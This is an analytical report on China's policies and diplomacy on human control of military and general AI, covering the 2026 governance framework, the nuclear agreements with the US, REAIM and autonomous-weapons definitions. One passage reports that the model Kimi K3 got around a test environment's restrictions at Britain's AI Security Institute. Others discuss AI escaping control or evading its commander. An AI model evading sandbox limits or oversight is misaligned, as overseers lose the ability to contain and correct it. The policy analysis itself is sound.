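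The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14, the day after Chen's article. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it with research institutes and companies. Its preface no longer places the danger entirely in the future. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. A page later, the framework makes promoting innovation the top priority of safety governance, while taking the prevention of risks as both its starting point and its goal.

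The framework is guidance without legal force. Martin explains that China does have binding rules for AI services offered to the public, which must pass a government security review and register before launch. But a model can cause trouble before that review, while its developer is still testing it. Approval also does not make a model easy to contain afterwards. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

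In May 2026, the regulator and other bodies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions, according to The Straits Times. This provision closely resembles PLA Daily's position on commanders, and hasty approval would weaken it in the same way.

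Xi has endorsed the general aim. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Two days later, the PLA's news site carried a Xinhua commentary on the speech. The commentary said that making AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles, and it repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

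Others have started to propose specific measures. In People's Daily on December 1, 2026, Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, named systems running out of control as a danger to public safety. He proposed audit trails for high-risk AI, with people ready to step in when it fails. Zhang runs a provincial academy, so his article is better evidence of what people can now discuss because of Xi's phrase than of what the government will do.

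### Does caution about weapons extend to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. Lu sees China spreading AI through industry and government on shared infrastructure, while the United States concentrates on building more capable models. Lu considers the Chinese approach more stable and easier to control, but harder to coordinate, and thinks it makes breakthroughs harder to predict.

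Officials may recognize the danger even though the strategic documents don't mention AGI. The 2024 framework describes a machine that competes with humans for power, a danger that can be described without defining AGI. Chinese developers use the term openly. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, wrote in September 2026 that the heads of two leading companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had recently discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation. But ministries direct their attention and money according to strategic documents, so a goal that these documents don't name is unlikely to get its own safety program.

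The PLA's caution about weapons applies only in part to AGI. Its argument from responsibility assumes that a commander can refuse the machine's advice. That establishes who should decide, but it doesn't help if a system has learned to evade that person. Caution about reliability applies even less. An officer who distrusts a drone because it confuses fishing boats with radars wants a more capable drone, whereas the 2026 framework is concerned with systems that become too capable. An army that makes its systems more capable to fix such errors could therefore increase the risk the framework describes.

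The shared term "loss of control" (失控) is also misleading. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary distinguished between a thing that stops working according to the rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. Both a jammed drone flying in circles and a superintelligence could fit the first meaning. When PLA authors list loss of control among the risks of military AI, many of them may mean malfunctions like the drone's.

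The military's interest in controlling its weapons overlaps to some extent with the larger fear that AI could escape human control. Specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences listed superintelligence as a concern in 2019, so that fear has reached at least one PLA institution. The PLA might also develop practices for weapons that would help with more general systems, such as testing them against an enemy who tries to deceive them, or keeping a way to shut them down that does not depend on their own software. But the people who have written most explicitly about AI escaping control work for the internet regulator and its standards committee, not for the military.

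### Who the statements are for

One objection is that talking about human control doesn't commit China to anything. Xi spoke about it at an international conference, Jiang used it to criticize Washington, and CISS published its collection in English. A government that wanted to slow its rivals while secretly building autonomous weapons would make the same statements.

Much of the writing, however, is for a domestic audience. PLA Daily's contributors write in Chinese for the officers who will use these systems. More than three quarters of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defense industry or other state bodies. Complaints there about weak testing and unreliable communications would do little to impress foreigners, but they can help get the problems fixed.

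Statements to one's own side aren't necessarily sincere either. A newspaper that tells officers every week that machines cannot replace them may be calming people who fear that, and this too carries little risk. The technical complaints are more convincing than the slogans because the people who made them had something to lose. The warning to PLA commanders about flattery is also hard to dismiss as public relations, since it was that their own judgment could lead the machine astray.

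## What China has agreed to and refused abroad

Since 2023, China has agreed to several international commitments on human control of military AI and declined others. Most of those it agreed to would not restrict the PLA's known programs, which makes them weaker evidence of restraint than commitments that forbid something the PLA would like to do.

### The 2024 nuclear agreement

Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and for care in developing military AI. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made the nuclear statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step for the two nuclear powers in addressing a long-term strategic risk. By that account, the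 leaders were agreeing on a principle early rather than stopping an existing program.

Chinese descriptions of the agreement can sound broader than the American text, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". Qi Haotian writes that humans must retain control over the weapons. Control over a weapon could also include guarding it, aiming it and being able to stop it. But Sun and Qi are scholars summarizing the agreement, so their wording doesn't commit China to anything more.

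Either version rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself when sensors detect an attack. Xi gives up little by promising this, because he has little reason to want a machine that would take the launch decision away from him as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Here, Party control and human control over the machine both require a person to make that decision.

The agreement allows AI to carry out the steps that lead up to a decision to use nuclear weapons. These are detecting an attack, judging whether it is real, choosing targets for a response and advising the leader.

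Suppose an early-warning program checks satellite data every minute and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 checks. With about 526,000 minutes in a year, it would produce about five false alarms annually. Real attacks are far rarer, so nearly every alarm would be false. Each could still reach a leader with ten minutes to respond, who could start a nuclear war by mistake despite having full control over the decision.

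PLA researchers fear that American AI will help find China's missiles, which gives the PLA a reason to want faster warning. Qi writes that a weaker side may feel it has to "use it or lose it" if it doubts its missiles would survive a first strike. Better warning might ease that fear, but a false warning would be most dangerous if it reached a leader who was already afraid of losing the missiles.

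Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic" and wants both sides to also consider AI's possible benefits. He names secrecy, the difficulty of verification and mutual distrust as obstacles to deeper cooperation. Qi does not discuss a ban, but he says AI enters strategic decisions at many stages, which could make a ban even harder to verify. Inspectors might have to examine software that filters radar noise or ranks incoming messages, as well as check who controls the launch button.

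Sun would instead divide nuclear operations into steps, assess the risk at each one and look for limits that both countries could accept. One such limit might require two independent sensors and a human analyst to confirm a warning before it reaches the leader. This would restrict the PLA more than the Lima agreement does, because it would apply to the information a leader receives as well as to his decision.

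Sun also wants other nuclear powers to adopt the principle, perhaps through the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. That includes China, which had accepted a narrower principle on the same subject with Washington.

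### The Trump–Xi talks in 2026

According to Sun, China and the United States held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI again. China's foreign ministry confirmed this in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry spoke of developing and governing AI but did not mention weapons.

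The leaders added some detail when Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China–US AI Dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's own account of the talks emphasized preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse mainly involves people giving machines bad orders, which is closer to the Ministry of State Security's concerns than to an army losing control of a weapon.

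An incident channel might prevent a malfunction from starting a fight, though it would not stop the PLA from building or firing anything. If a Chinese drone swarm lost its radio link and flew toward an American ship, Beijing could tell Washington that nobody had ordered an attack. Qi would limit the channel to establishing whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. The two sides would share the time window, the sector affected, any signs of deception, their confidence about who was responsible, and their efforts to contain the problem. The PLA would have to admit a failure quickly for this to work, which may be hard for officers who hide bad news from their own superiors.

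Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two different limits, first speaking of "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. He also used the term "super intelligence", which the leaders had agreed on in September, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

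The narrower limit would prevent an AI system from starting a war by itself. But it would allow an officer to launch forty drones and let them choose every target, because a human was involved in launching the operation. "Involved" might also mean only that a human accepted a recommendation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

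No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account includes nothing about military decisions. If Bessent described the exchange accurately, Xi went further than he and Biden had in Lima, where they specifically promised human control only over nuclear weapons. A television interview with an American official is weak evidence of exactly what Xi accepted, though he may well have agreed, since he has often said similar things. The interview also gives PLA commanders no rule to follow.

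### Why China stopped signing REAIM documents

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding documents. China endorsed the first document but not the next two. The table includes RSIS's counts from February 26, 2026, and the count that Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives for the end of the last summit.

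| Summit | Document | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 by February 26 | No | No |

China declined the Seoul blueprint, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later in Lima it accepted a narrower version of the same principle. The Seoul passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover early warning and advice to leaders. The Lima text leaves open whether human control extends to these.

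Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña. In his official statement, he called on countries to keep weapon systems under human control, respect humanitarian law and support the United Nations in playing "its due role". He also said that China would develop military AI according to its own security needs but would not join an arms race. The statement contained no direct reason for China's refusal to sign, although Li's call for rules based on "broad consensus" suggests that China prefers the United Nations as a forum.

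Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote more explicitly that China found terms such as "responsible use" vague, feared that the rules would lock in the West's lead, and wanted to keep room for its own military research while it was catching up. Jin added that countries could not easily verify compliance and that the declaration lacked practical binding force. These complaints partly conflict, since a declaration with no binding force can't do much to restrict Chinese research. Jin's article is also a city newspaper reporter's interpretation of why the government acted as it did.

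An objection to the forum cannot fully explain China's later reluctance, because China endorsed the forum's 2023 document. It might have become less willing to endorse the documents as they grew more detailed. It also prefers the United Nations, where it has more influence over the text. But RSIS notes that the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, so the two processes are less separate than that preference implies.

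An objection to the nuclear passage might explain China's refusal in 2024, but not its refusal in 2026, because the A Coruña document left out human control over nuclear decisions. Beijing may have been more bothered by the document's support for national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, and for structured processes for design, development and testing. Signing would not have forced the PLA to reveal how it tests weapons, but other countries could then have asked whether China was meeting that standard.

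China seems to accept general principles but resist detailed expectations that other countries have drafted. This explanation fits better than a refusal of all limits, because China accepted the nuclear principle and the 2023 call. It is an inference from three summits, and the American refusal in 2026 shows that such reluctance is not uniquely Chinese.

### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

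China appears more willing to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons, but what it would give up depends on how those weapons are defined. In 2018 its diplomats supported banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their definition lists five characteristics, and a weapon must have all five to meet it.

The table applies the definition to a drone that patrols a stretch of coast, finds enemy radars and attacks them without human approval. In the first case, an operator watches the drone and can recall it. In the second, jamming has cut the link between them.

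| Condition in the 2018 definition | Drone with a working link | Drone after jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough force to kill | Met | Met |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Not met, because an operator supervises | Probably not met, because an operator had control earlier |
| Impossible to terminate: nobody can stop it once it starts | Not met | Met |
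| Indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of conditions, situations or targets | Not met, because it seeks radars | Not met |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Not met, because its software is fixed | Not met |

The drone falls outside the Chinese definition in both cases but inside the American one, which covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. The American definition does not ban the drone either. As Qi explains, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some autonomous weapons need senior review before development and again before fielding.

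A weapon that met all five of China's conditions would kill indiscriminately, change in ways its makers did not expect and ignore orders to stop, so a commander would have little use for it. Kania, who has studied PLA writing, criticized China's position as strategic ambiguity. China could support a ban in Geneva while the PLA developed autonomous weapons that the ban would not cover.

China refined its position in a 2022 working paper that divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It still defined unacceptable weapons by the five characteristics. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. Their use must also follow humanitarian law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and keep harm to civilians proportionate.

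The rule on suspension is stricter than anything in the 2018 definition. If China applied it literally, the PLA could not use a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link, and designers would have to make such drones return or shut down. But such a drone is not "unacceptable" either, because it is neither indiscriminate nor evolving. It falls between the paper's two groups, as many weapons might in a real war.

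States took up the question again in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts had finished three years of work on September 5 with a weakened report, though a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, along with Iran and European and NATO countries, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

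All 128 parties had to agree, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The states therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

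China's willingness has some significance because Washington and Moscow would not go as far. But because other countries were opposed, China never had to accept a particular text. A protocol based on its 2018 definition would barely restrict the PLA, while one that also covered recallable drones could affect much of what it is trying to build.

### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

Unofficial talks cannot bind the PLA, but they can expose such differences before diplomats write them into an agreement. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Each side has released research reports and three reports on AI terminology.

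In these parallel glossaries, each side defines terms as it understands them, without having to accept the other's definitions. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and then each gave its own definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Agreeing on joint definitions might have taken years for just a few terms, or produced wording vague enough to hide the disagreement.

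"Human control" is a good example of a term that a glossary has to clarify. The United States and China could both sign a sentence about it and expect different weapons from each other, because their official standards differ. The American directive focuses on human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch. China's 2022 paper focuses on whether people can suspend the weapon at any time. An officer who carefully chooses a target and then fires a missile that nobody can recall may therefore satisfy the American standard but not the Chinese one. If the officer instead launches a swarm that can be recalled, but barely understands how it chooses targets, that comes closer to the Chinese standard and may fail the American one.

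Sun describes Track II participants as think-tank experts, scholars and retired military officers, so the people in these talks are not the serving officers who would have to follow any rule. The CISS collection has five authors, who list posts at Tsinghua, Tongji and Peking universities. None lists a position in the PLA. CISS does commissioned research for national ministries and names the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, but not the defense ministry. It therefore appears better able to reach China's diplomats than its military commanders.

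Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", though he contributes to such work as an expert and so has a reason to view it favorably. He also wants participants to overcome bureaucratic barriers and bring their findings into military decisions and weapons development, which suggests that much of their work has not yet reached them.
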